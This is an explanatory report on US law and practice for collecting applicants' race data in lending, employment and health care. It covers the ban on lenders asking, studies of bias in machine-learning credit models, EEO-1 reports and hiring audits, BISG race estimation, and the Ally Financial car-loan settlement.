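Lenders could have ignored a voluntary rule at no cost. The industry still objected to the cost because banks expected examiners to press them to collect the data, and the government to require it later. BankersOnline's *Final Action on Monitoring Data*, from the banking trade press, called the 1996 withdrawal possibly the most significant cost saving of the year, "compared to what might have been". Congress imposed the requirement for small-business loans anyway in 2010, while the ban was still in force.

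According to GAO, a requirement to collect the data would mean that lenders had to link computer systems, write software, store and verify the data, and train staff, and they would pass part of the cost on to borrowers. GAO could not quantify that cost. Some researchers and consumer groups expected it to be modest, since many lenders already did the same work for mortgages. Banks replied that mortgages and other loans often ran on separate systems, sometimes in separate subsidiaries.

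One cheaper option was to cover only small-business or car loans, where applicants often appear in person. But small-business loans vary so much that lenders might have to report many details of each one before anyone could interpret the figures. Another option was for lenders to give the data on race only to regulators, who can already see the underwriting files. Lenders would then not have to report the loan details as well, but researchers and the public would learn nothing from the data.

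All of this bears on how broadly lenders should be required to ask applicants their race, but it does not justify stopping a lender that is willing to pay to do so. Some lenders told the Fed in 1995 that the ban itself cost them money because they had to use different forms and staff training for different products.

### What did mortgage disclosure achieve?

Supporters of wider collection often point to HMDA. Kumar and colleagues report their argument that it gave plaintiffs evidence for lawsuits or led lenders to curb their own discrimination, so other lenders should face a similar rule. HMDA's requirement to report applicants' race took effect in 1990. According to Bogen and colleagues, the 1992 data showed a significant rise in mortgage lending to minority and lower-income communities. Publishing the 1991 data also led to more community activism and helped to change lenders' practices.

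The timing is consistent with disclosure having caused the rise, but does not establish it. Bogen and colleagues caution that the data may have recorded changes that were already under way. Mortgage rates were falling in the early 1990s, which would have increased lending anyway. Earlier HMDA reports covered the location of loans but not the race of applicants, so researchers also lack a good baseline. A convincing test would compare lenders that had to report with similar lenders that did not.

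The dates also separate collecting race data from publishing it, two policies that the debate tends to conflate. Mortgage lenders had recorded race since the 1970s, but the improvements that supporters cite came after publication began. If HMDA did reduce discrimination, it may have done so because community groups and regulators could read the figures. A lender that ran its own survey and kept the results private might not behave any differently.

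HMDA's value as a screening tool is better established. Regulators told GAO that they used the data to find lenders that denied an unusually high number of minority applicants, or charged them more, compared with similar lenders in the same area. Examiners then had to work out why. In 2008 the data did not include credit scores or the size of a loan relative to the value of the home, so critics could argue that racial gaps in denials or pricing reflected differences in risk.

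### What could regulators see outside mortgages?

GAO found much less evidence on other loans. It reviewed eight studies of lending to minority-owned businesses, most of them based on a survey that the Fed ran about every five years. All eight found that lenders denied these businesses credit, or charged them higher rates, significantly more often than white-owned ones. Two studies of the 1998 survey found that Black-owned businesses were about twice as likely to be denied. Discrimination remained a possible explanation after controlling for credit scores, personal wealth, bankruptcies and the firm's finances.

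But the survey questioned borrowers, so it could suggest a problem across the market without helping to identify the lenders responsible. The Fed decided in 2007 to discontinue it, partly because of the cost. GAO found only one study of car loans that met its criteria, and it suggested that discrimination could play a role. GAO also found two studies of credit cards, which reached different conclusions about whether minority cardholders paid higher rates than comparable white cardholders.

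The lack of data also affected enforcement. During the rulemaking that ended in 2003, one regional Federal Reserve Bank told the Fed that, without data, its examiners could not conduct thorough fair lending examinations of non-mortgage products or properly review complaints about them. GAO found that agencies concentrated on mortgages partly because data were available for them. Lifting the ban would have reduced these problems only if lenders had then collected the data.

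GAO made no recommendation in 2008. In a 2009 follow-up, it suggested that Congress consider requiring more data on both mortgages and other loans. GAO now lists that suggestion as implemented because of the Dodd-Frank Act, although the law's data requirements covered only small-business lending outside mortgages.

### What does hiding an attribute do to a model's decisions?

The Fed made its decision before machine learning became common in lending. In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (2022), Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues tested how rules on collecting and using gender data affect machine-learning models. They trained models on public data from more than 300,000 borrowers at Home Credit, an international consumer lender, under three sets of rules. The first, as in Singapore, lets lenders collect gender and use it in the model. The second, as in the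 European Union, lets them collect it but not use it as an input to individual decisions. The third, as in the US outside mortgages, forbids both. Because the borrowers were the same in each case, any difference in the results came from the rules.

Ovchinnikov's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, reports that removing gender from the model increased discrimination against women nearly 2.8 times and reduced profit by about 0.25%. The Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* describes a simulation in which letting the model use gender cut women's rejection rates by 30 to 50% and left men's unchanged.

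The researchers based the figure of 2.8 on positive predictive value, normally the share of approved applicants who repay, and compared that share for men and women. This resembles the second test in the example of one thousand applicants, which checks whether an approval means the same risk in each group. Another definition of fairness could produce a different multiple. The multiple also does not show how large the original gap was.

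Women in this setting were better credit risks than men with the same recorded characteristics, but they were a minority of past borrowers. A model without gender data predicts the average for everyone with the same characteristics, and that average mostly reflects men, so it overstates women's risk. If the minority group is riskier, the model understates its risk. The invented figures below show both cases for a lender that rejects anyone whose predicted chance of default exceeds 10%. Within each case, the borrowers have identical files.

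| Past borrowers with identical files | Actual default rate | Prediction with the attribute hidden | Decision, attribute hidden | Decision, attribute used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: 80 men | 12% | 11% | Reject | Reject |
| Case 1: 20 women | 7% | 11% | Reject | Approve |
| Case 2: 80 white borrowers | 8% | 9% | Approve | Approve |
| Case 2: 20 Black borrowers | 13% | 9% | Approve | Reject |

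In case 1, hiding gender leads the model to refuse loans to creditworthy women. In case 2, when race is hidden, Black applicants receive loans that a model with full information would refuse. These loans may help them by giving them access to credit, or harm them if they cannot repay.

Kelley states this condition in the Ivey Business School's *An Interview with Stephanie Kelley*, saying that women would be better off because they are more creditworthy and are the minority. The audit by Coots and colleagues found that one platform's model overestimated women's risk but underestimated Black borrowers' risk, so the result for gender does not automatically apply to race. At another lender, with different inputs and past borrowers, a model could overestimate Black borrowers' risk.

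As on that platform, this may not show up in a model's overall accuracy. In *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences*, a study of car loans at a European bank, Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019) found that removing gender from the model changed the proportions of women and men accepted but not the model's accuracy.

The study by Kelley and colleagues is also weaker evidence against the ban on asking than it first appears. The 2.8 figure measures the effect of removing gender from the model. US mortgage lenders collect applicants' race but are not allowed to use it in their decisions, so lifting the ban on asking would not by itself undo that kind of harm. It would move other US lenders closer to the European rules, under which the researchers reduced discrimination by removing some men from the training data, adding more women, or taking gender into account when choosing the model's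 settings. Each method reduced accuracy or profit somewhat.

For lenders that cannot legally collect gender, they estimated it with a second model, trained in a country where collection is legal. The estimates were up to 91% accurate. Using them in place of actual gender reduced discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. But a US lender that used estimated sex or race in its credit decisions would conflict with § 1002.6.

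Kelley and colleagues conclude that lenders should be able to collect protected attributes, at a minimum to measure discrimination. For race, the case for measuring is stronger than the case for using race in the model, because the direction of the error can differ between lenders and each lender has to measure to find out.

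## Why do employers and health-care organisations collect what most lenders may not?

Large employers must collect data on the race of their current workers, while most lenders are barred from collecting it from credit applicants. It is less clear that employers must collect it from job applicants. Federal law allows hospitals and health insurers to ask patients about race but rarely requires it, so the common claim that health-care organisations must also collect this data is mostly wrong. The employment rules may also change, because the agency that collects employers' figures proposed in July 2026 to stop.

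### Reports on employees

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, requires employers to keep relevant records and file the reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) prescribes. The EEOC introduced its main report, the EEO-1, in 1966. Private employers with at least 100 employees must file it every year, as must federal contractors with at least 50 that meet certain criteria. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports that companies count male and female workers in ten broad job categories, and workers of each race and ethnicity. The EEOC estimates in the Federal Register (2026) that about 110,000 employers file. Roughly 6,000 local unions, 6,600 state and local governments and 10,500 public school systems must file similar reports every two years.

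An employee who declines to state her race is still counted. Bogen and colleagues explain that the employer must first invite her to identify herself, but if she declines, it may classify her from its records or by looking at her. Until 2005, the EEOC preferred that employers identify workers' race by observation. Its original instructions discouraged employers from asking and told them to report the minority group to which a worker appeared to belong. A ban on asking like the one in credit, if read narrowly, would not have stopped employers from completing the form under those instructions.

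The EEO-1 is of little use for testing a hiring model because it counts an employer's workers but leaves out the applicants it rejected. Suppose two new companies each employ 10 Black and 90 white workers in the same jobs, so their EEO-1 reports show the same racial totals. The first chose from 100 Black and 900 white applicants and hired 10% of each group. The second chose from 400 Black and 600 white applicants and hired 2.5% of the Black applicants and 15% of the white applicants, for an adverse impact ratio of 0.17.

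### The plan to end the reports

On July 21, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose abolishing the EEO-1 and related reports. Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein, in *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*, note that the proposal also covers the records that support these reports. It was still a proposal when the comment period closed on August 24. Employers must keep filing until the EEOC issues a final rule, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association. But the EEOC had not announced the opening of the 2026 collection in May, and Parsons Behle, in *EEOC Seeks to End EEO-1 Reporting Requirements for Large Employers*, advised companies to gather the figures and wait to see whether the filing portal opened.

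One of the EEOC's reasons resembles the Fed's fear in 2003 that lenders would misuse the answers. The EEOC worries that employers who see a statistical imbalance will try to correct it by discriminating, this time against workers who are not considered minorities. It cites a case in which an appeals court held that a jury could reasonably find that Novant Health fired a white male executive because of his race or sex, during a drive to diversify its leadership. Cases like this are evidence that some employers act on the make-up of their workforce, but they don't show that a federal form prompted them to. A company that wants to set diversity targets can count its own staff without the form.

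The EEOC also argues that the reports may be unconstitutional. When government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In the EEOC's view, making every large employer sort its workers by race, with no allegation against most of them, fails that test. The main Supreme Court cases it relies on concern university admissions, public contracts and voting districts, where race affected what people received or how officials grouped their votes. The analogy is open to challenge because the reports only count workers and don't allocate anything to them. If courts accepted the argument, it could also be used against the collection of mortgage data, which lenders likewise gather without any allegation of wrongdoing.

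The EEOC's other main complaint is cost. It estimates that the EEO-1 costs the agency about $3.9 million a year, mostly for contractors, and it would rather request data from a particular employer after someone files a charge. Kalpana Kotagal, the dissenting commissioner, called this "kneecapping its ability to protect workers", Greene reports. The EEOC's alternative depends on someone complaining first, and rejected applicants seldom know how others fared. It also works only if the employer has kept data on race.

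Even if the reports ended, employers would still be much freer than lenders to ask about race. The proposal would remove a duty to count employees by race, but it would not forbid companies to ask.

### Data on job applicants

Title VII has no equivalent of the credit ban, so an employer may ask applicants about race. The EEOC has long warned that the question can look like evidence of discrimination unless the employer has a legitimate reason, such as tracking who applies. It suggests asking on a tear-off sheet, so that whoever makes the hiring decision doesn't see the answer.

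The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, come closest to a general duty to collect applicants' race. They cover any procedure an employer uses to choose people, from a typing test to an algorithm that ranks résumés. An employer should keep records that show how its procedures affect each race, sex and ethnic group, which requires counting applicants as well as hires. Employers with 100 or fewer employees may keep simpler records. Applicants can decline to give this information.

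Sources differ on how binding this is. The Guidelines use the word "should", and Bogen and colleagues write that not all employers have to track applicants' race, though many choose to. In a note from May, DirectEmployers (2026) treats the records as an obligation and tells employers to keep collecting the data. No agency receives the figures every year, so they stay with the employer unless an investigator or a plaintiff obtains them.

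The Guidelines are the source of the four-fifths rule, or "80% rule", which auditors often apply to credit. Federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, so a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. For example, if an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8, which meets the threshold.

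An employer that fails the four-fifths rule has not necessarily broken the law. Mondaq describes how, under the Guidelines, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must conduct a formal validation study to show that the procedure is related to the job. For example, a company might check whether people who score well on its test later perform better at work. An employer needs a record of applicants' race to tell whether it must conduct such a study.

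### What is left of the Guidelines

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. It also concluded that the guidelines' validation requirements go well beyond Title VII. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations.

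The EEOC plans to repeal its version of the Guidelines in two parts, because it has more power over some of its rules than others. In its 2026 regulatory plan, the EEOC acknowledges that under Title VII it can write binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The validation standards are therefore its interpretation of the law, which it can withdraw more easily. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the repeal to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC projected final action on the interpretive parts in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, so the Guidelines would still apply at the end of 2026. The law firm Seyfarth describes a second, separate initiative for the recordkeeping provisions.

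Employers would still have their main reason to keep the data after repeal. Congress wrote disparate impact liability into Title VII in 1991, so neither the EEOC nor the Justice Department can delete it the way the CFPB deleted the effects test from Regulation B. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that employers can still face liability on this theory because the Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law. Federal agencies have orders to give such cases low priority, but a rejected applicant can sue on her own, and an employer without data on its applicants would struggle to rebut her statistics.

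### Federal contractors

Until January 2025, federal contractors had a firmer duty under Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965. The order forbade them to discriminate and required affirmative action. Under the Labor Department's rules, contractors had to ask job applicants their race, ethnicity and sex. They could ask at any stage of hiring if they asked everyone, and they could not use the answers to choose among candidates. Applicants could decline to answer. The contractor would then record them as "unknown" or, if they appeared in person, could classify them by sight.

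President Trump revoked the order on January 21, 2025, and with it the special duty to ask applicants about race. Two statutes on disability and veterans remain in force. DirectEmployers notes that the Labor Department can still audit contractors under them, and contractors still invite applicants to disclose a disability or veteran status. On race, contractors are now in the same position as other employers under Title VII. Some states have their own reporting rules. DirectEmployers lists California, Illinois and Massachusetts, and the Massachusetts law requires employers to submit their latest EEO-1 report. These state rules cover existing employees, so they do little to replace the lost data on applicants.

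### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

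The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, of each race or ethnicity, and of each combination, such as Hispanic women. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. Each group's adverse impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone who sues under Title VII.

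Although the law requires results by race, it does not require employers to collect race. Auditors normally use records of real candidates, who can decline to give their race or sex. Auditors leave candidates of unknown race or sex out of the ratios, and the published summary must include the number left out. The city's guidance does not allow auditors to fill the gaps with inferred race. If an employer has too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data and explain where it came from. An audit can therefore satisfy the law while leaving out most of an employer's applicants. Non-response can also distort the ratios, as it can in a lender's survey.

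Few employers appear to publish audits. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders can't tell which employers use a tool that the law covers, so the 18 reports don't establish a compliance rate of 5%. An employer that lets a human make the final choice may conclude that it is exempt. The researchers called this "null compliance" because a missing audit may or may not be lawful.

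The New York State Comptroller's office audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department in charge had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, and staff at the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Candidates rarely know that software scored them, so a system that relies on complaints will miss most violations.

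### Patients and health-plan members

Health-care organisations collect race widely, but few federal rules require it. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, which include most hospitals. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) states in its Title VI regulations that recipients "should have available" racial and ethnic data on the people they serve. Hospitals first gathered this information in the 1960s to show that they were not segregated and that patients had equal access. The regulations do not require an annual form with fixed categories like the EEO-1.

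Section 4302 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, directs the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to ensure that federally conducted or supported health programmes and surveys collect data on race, ethnicity, sex, primary language and disability, to the extent practicable. HHS has to build the questions into its programmes, and data can be collected under the section only if Congress appropriates money for that purpose. HHS adopted standard questions in 2011 for its own health surveys. Those surveys do not cover a private insurer's ordinary customers, and participants can leave the question blank.

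Community health centres that receive federal grants must report how many patients they serve by race and ethnicity, including how many did not answer. Most hospitals have faced less pressure. Medicare began asking them, as a quality measure, whether they collected demographic data, but they could answer no, and Medicare dropped the measure in 2025.

Health insurers were unsure for years whether they could ask people their race. Many believed it was illegal until legal analysis concluded that Title VI, the Affordable Care Act and several state laws justified collecting the data without expressly requiring it, according to Bogen and colleagues. Insurers may not use the data to discriminate, for instance by steering members toward particular products. In some cases they are not allowed to ask when a person applies for coverage, so they usually survey members afterward. A careful lender running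 a self-test would also wait until after the application to ask.

Some states require more data collection than the federal government does, and others restrict it more. Massachusetts has required acute-care hospitals to collect race and ethnicity since 2007. A 2021 Connecticut law requires providers with suitable electronic records to ask patients their race, ethnicity and language, though patients may refuse to answer. Other states limit insurers' questions about race at enrolment, which protects applicants from an insurer that might use race to decide whom to cover.

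Health-care providers may ask patients their race, but they have struggled to persuade most patients to report it voluntarily. Bogen and colleagues link the low response to distrust and fear of discrimination. Many health plans fill the gaps by estimating race from surnames and addresses. Experts advise them to use these estimates only for statistics about groups and to keep them out of patients' medical records, where a clinician might mistake them for facts.

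### Decision tools in patient care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 HHS rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which range from AI systems to paper flowcharts that clinicians use to make decisions. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or certain other protected attributes as inputs, and then to reduce the risk that they will lead to discrimination. These duties took effect on May 1, 2025. That October, a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but not its provision on tools, which was still in force at the end of 2025. However, a presidential order of April 2025 tells federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, which may limit enforcement.

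The rule does not require a hospital to ask patients their race or to compare a tool's results by race. A hospital could meet the duty to identify tools by reading their lists of inputs. That would catch a kidney-function formula that adjusts its result for Black patients, but not a tool that disadvantages Black patients without using race. The general ban on discrimination still covers such a tool.

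### The duties side by side

| Rule | Who collects | From whom | Purpose | May the person decline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEO-1 | Private employers with 100 or more employees; some contractors with 50 or more | Employees | Enforcing Title VII | Yes, but the employer may classify them anyway |
| Uniform Guidelines | Employers in general; the text says "should" | Applicants and employees | Detecting adverse impact in selection | Yes |
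| Executive Order 11246, until January 2025 | Federal contractors | Applicants and employees | Checking contractors' hiring | Yes, but the contractor could classify those it met |
| Local Law 144 | No duty to collect; employers must obtain an audit | Candidates, where data exist | Publishing bias audits of hiring tools | Yes |
| Title VI | Recipients of federal money; the text says "should" | Patients and other beneficiaries | Checking equal access | Yes |
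| Section 4302 | HHS, through programmes and surveys | Participants | Measuring health disparities | Yes |
| Section 1557 rule on tools | No duty to collect | Not applicable | Reducing discrimination by decision tools | Not applicable |

### What explains the difference?

The risk of misuse does not explain the difference well. A hiring manager who learns an applicant's race can discriminate as easily as a loan officer can, and an insurer could use race to avoid members it expects to be costly. Employers and insurers manage that risk by limiting who sees the answers and what they may do with them. The Fed instead chose to keep the information from most lenders. Bogen and colleagues see no immediately apparent reason for the law to treat mortgages and other credit so differently. They suspect historical accident, and the comparison with employment and health care supports their view.

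The statute that banned employment discrimination also gave the EEOC power to demand records and reports, and the agency used that power within two years. Employers also faced disparate impact suits and could use the figures to defend themselves. ECOA does not mention a general reporting system, and most of the lending industry opposed relaxing the ban on asking applicants their race.

Health care had a purpose for the data beyond compliance. *Unequal Treatment*, a 2003 report by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, found unacceptable racial disparities in care and recommended systematic collection of race data. Insurers and providers then began a joint voluntary effort to measure and reduce the gaps. They could present the work as improving care, whereas a lender that finds a disparity has mostly found a legal problem. Some health plans admitted that they hesitated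 to collect the data because they feared accusations of discrimination, but they could go ahead once lawyers told them that asking was legal, which it is not for most lenders.

### Has collecting the data reduced disparities?

Nobody has established that collecting data on race by itself reduces disparities. Job segregation has declined since 1964, and some racial gaps in health care have narrowed since 2003, but Bogen and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from their comparison of the sectors whether data collection was a cause. Civil rights enforcement, medical advances and wider insurance coverage could all have contributed.

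The best evidence from employment is about the effect of regulation more than the effect of collecting data. In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), the economist Conrad Miller used EEO-1 reports to follow workplaces as their employers became federal contractors. Five years after a workplace first came under the contractor rules, the Black share of its employees had risen by 0.8 percentage points on average. The comparison workplaces also filed EEO-1 reports, so reporting alone cannot explain the difference. Contractors also had to take affirmative action and submit to audits. However, Miller could not have measured the effect without the reports.

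A health-care study comes closer to showing how data on race can help correct an algorithm. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that selected patients for a programme of extra help with complex needs. The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for illness, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the software underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients automatically selected for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers could detect the problem because the hospital had both its patients' medical records and their own answers about race. They worked with the developer on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost,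 which cut the measured bias by 84%. The study did not follow patients to see whether their health improved.

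## How do lenders and regulators estimate an applicant's race?

Lenders and regulators usually estimate an applicant's race from surname and address. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates each person's probability of being Hispanic, white, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, or multiracial. Federal agencies used it in 2013 to build their case against the car lender Ally Financial, and then to decide which borrowers would share $80 million.

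Marc Elliott of the research institute RAND and his colleagues published BISG in 2009 as a way to study racial disparities in health care. Elliott told the Los Angeles Times (2016) that he had not known it had spread to lending. By then, anyone with a credit card, a car loan or almost any other debt except a mortgage might have had their name and address run through the formula.

Earlier methods used the surname or the address alone. Surnames identify Hispanic and Asian applicants well but Black applicants poorly, because Black and white Americans share many surnames. Addresses better distinguish Black from white applicants because many neighbourhoods are segregated. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) compared the methods on mortgage applicants who had reported their race. For Black applicants, the correlation between estimated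 and reported race was 0.40 using surname alone, 0.58 using address alone and 0.70 using BISG, where 1 would be perfect. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, BISG reached 0.81 and 0.83, only slightly better than surname alone.

### From a name and address to a probability

The CFPB's version works as follows:

1. Look up the surname in a Census Bureau table. The table covers 151,671 surnames, each held by at least 100 people in the 2000 census, and gives the racial breakdown of the people who hold each one. Of people named Smith, 73% are white and 22% are Black.
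2. Find the census block group that contains the address. This is a small area, one step up from a single block. If the address is too vague, use the five-digit zip code.
3. For each racial group, calculate what share of its national adult population lives in that area.
4. Combine the figures using Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives.

The formula is:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

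Here r is a racial or ethnic group, s is a surname and g is an area. P(r | s, g) is the probability that a person with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r. P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of members of group r who live in area g. Σ means adding up the same product for every group r′, which makes the probabilities total 100%.

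Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. An applicant with that name lives in an area that is home to 0.03% of all Black people and 0.01% of all white people. Multiplying the two shares for each group gives 0.5 × 0.0003 = 0.00015 for Black and 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 for white. The first is three times the second, so the estimated probability is 75% that the applicant is Black and 25% that the applicant is white.

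The area in this example could still be mostly white. On the CFPB's 2010 population figures, it would contain about 8,200 Black adults and 15,700 white adults. An easy mistake is to combine the surname with the area's own racial mix, as House Financial Services Committee staff (2015) seem to do when describing the method. That would give an estimate of only 34% Black, because it would count twice the fact that the country has fewer Black people than white people, which the surname table already reflects.

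BISG assumes that among people of the same race, surname and location are independent. In the example, this means that white people with this surname are as likely to live in the area as other white people. If a large white family with the name had settled there, making white people with the surname three times as likely as other white people to live in the area, the correct answer would be 50%, but BISG would still give 75%. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) calls the assumption strong and often implausible, partly because relatives who share a surname may live near each other.

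About 10% of people have a surname that is missing from the table. The CFPB dropped them from its analysis, so they got no estimate. Elliott and colleagues kept them, using the racial make-up of everyone with an unlisted surname.

### Cut-offs and weights

An auditor can apply a cut-off to the probabilities, treating everyone above, say, 80% as a member of the group and everyone else as a non-member. Or the auditor can use weighting, which counts each applicant toward each group in proportion to the probability that they belong to it. With weighting, a group's approval rate is the sum of approved applicants' probabilities of belonging to the group, divided by the same sum for all applicants.

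For example, a lender might reject an applicant who has an 82% chance of being Black and approve one who has a 53% chance. If the auditor uses an 80% cut-off, only the first applicant counts as Black, so the approval rate for Black applicants is 0%. If the auditor instead weights each applicant by probability, the two count as 1.35 Black applicants, of whom 0.53 got a loan, so the approval rate is 39%.

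The CFPB tested both methods on 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The table, calculated from the bureau's published counts, shows how many people each method assigned to a group.

| Group | Reported by applicants | Total using weights | Total above 80% cut-off | Share of the group that the cut-off found | Share of those above the cut-off who belonged to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
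| White | 157,856 | 151,832 | 143,432 | 88% | 97% |
| Black | 11,871 | 14,262 | 5,210 | 39% | 89% |
| Hispanic | 11,073 | 11,516 | 8,314 | 65% | 87% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 8,646 | 9,567 | 7,411 | 73% | 85% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 248 | 431 | 6 | 0.4% | 17% |

The 80% cut-off missed 61% of Black applicants. Those it found are unlikely to be typical, because it tends to leave out Black people with common surnames who live in mixed or mostly white areas. A Black applicant named Smith, for example, reaches 80% only in an area that is roughly two-thirds Black. A 50% cut-off would have found 60% of Black applicants, but 27% of the people it labelled Black would not have been Black.

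Weighting gave a total much closer to the actual number, though it overestimated the number of Black applicants by 20%. The CFPB suggested this was because the census describes the whole population, while mortgage applicants are disproportionately white. BISG was nearly useless for American Indian and multiracial applicants under either method.

These tests measure how well BISG classifies people, but good classification does not guarantee a correct estimate of the disparity between groups (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*).

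### Adding first names

A newer version, Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), multiplies each group's product by P(f | r), the share of that group with first name f. The formula becomes:

P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(f | r′) × P(g | r′)]

If the applicant in the earlier example has a first name twice as common among Black people as among white people, the odds that the applicant is Black double from 3:1 to 6:1, and the estimated probability rises from 75% to 86%. BIFSG also assumes that first names are independent of surnames and addresses among people of the same race.

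Lenders also use first names to estimate sex. According to the CFPB, they look up the name in Social Security records, which list the number of boys and girls given each name in each birth year.

Accuracy depends on where people live as well as on their race. Xin and colleagues studied North Carolina voters, who report their race when they register, and found that errors in estimated race varied with the racial make-up and economic conditions of the zip code. One lender tested BISG on its own mortgage applicants and told the CFPB that the method identified only 18.9% of the Black applicants and 56.9% of the Hispanic ones, according to an internal memo quoted by House Financial Services Committee staff. Those rates are well below the CFPB's own results with an 80% cut-off, so published accuracy figures may not apply to a particular lender's customers.

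### The case against Ally Financial

Ally bought car loans from more than 12,000 dealers. For each application it approved, Ally used a model of the borrower's risk to set a "buy rate", the minimum interest rate at which it would buy the loan. The dealer could charge the borrower up to 2.5 percentage points more, and Ally paid the dealer out of the extra interest. The limit was 2 points for loans longer than five years and for borrowers with the weakest credit. The case concerned this markup, which people at the dealerships chose, not the buy rate, which Ally set using the model.

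The CFPB and the Justice Department examined more than 800,000 loans that Ally bought between April 2011 and March 2012. Nobody had recorded the borrowers' race, so the agencies put BISG probabilities directly into their statistical models, which is a form of weighting. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013) gives these results:

| Borrowers | Extra markup compared with similar white borrowers | Number who paid more than the white average | Extra interest each, on average |
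|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.29 percentage points | About 100,000 | Over $300 |
| Hispanic | 0.20 percentage points | About 125,000 | Over $200 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.22 percentage points | About 10,000 | Over $200 |

The agencies measured the gaps using one year of loans, but the borrower counts cover the period up to December 2013, during which Ally bought another 1.3 million loans.

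Ally settled in December 2013 without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the evidence. It paid $80 million in damages and an $18 million penalty, in what the Justice Department called the federal government's largest settlement over discrimination in car loans.

### Who received the money?

Weighting allowed the agencies to measure a gap across 800,000 loans without deciding any borrower's race, but to hand out the money they had to decide who qualified. *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy, Part II* (2016), by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, includes internal slides that list the options the CFPB considered.

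One option was to pay people in proportion to their probabilities. A borrower who had overpaid by $200 and had a 40% chance of belonging to one of the three groups would get $80. Another option was to pay the full amount to everyone whose probability was above a cut-off. CFPB staff calculated that the cut-off would have to be as low as 30 to 40% to identify as many people as the estimated number of victims. They expected some money to reach white borrowers under either plan.

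The Justice Department wanted recipients to confirm their eligibility in writing and considered requiring them to do so under penalty of perjury. CFPB staff estimated that requiring written confirmation, with a 50% cut-off, would result in only 36,000 to 143,000 recipients, when the CFPB had already announced about 235,000 victims.

The agencies used a mix of approaches. They added up each borrower's estimated chances of being Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander, and handled borrowers differently depending on the total.

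| Combined probability | Letters sent | What the borrower had to do | Response by December 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 201,212 | Nothing, unless they wanted to opt out | 0.46% opted out |
| 50 to 95% | 218,457 | Sign and return a form | 47.92% returned it |
| Below 50% | None | Ask for a claim form | Claims on 88 loans |

To qualify, a borrower also had to have been "overcharged", meaning they paid more than the average markup for white borrowers. Many white borrowers paid more than that average too, so paying more was weak evidence that a dealer had treated a particular person unfairly.

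The settlement administrator mailed the cheques in January 2016 to about 301,000 recipients, covering about 235,000 loans, according to the CFPB's *Harmed Ally borrowers have been sent $80 million in damages* (2016). Ally paid about another $38.9 million to borrowers with loans from 2014.

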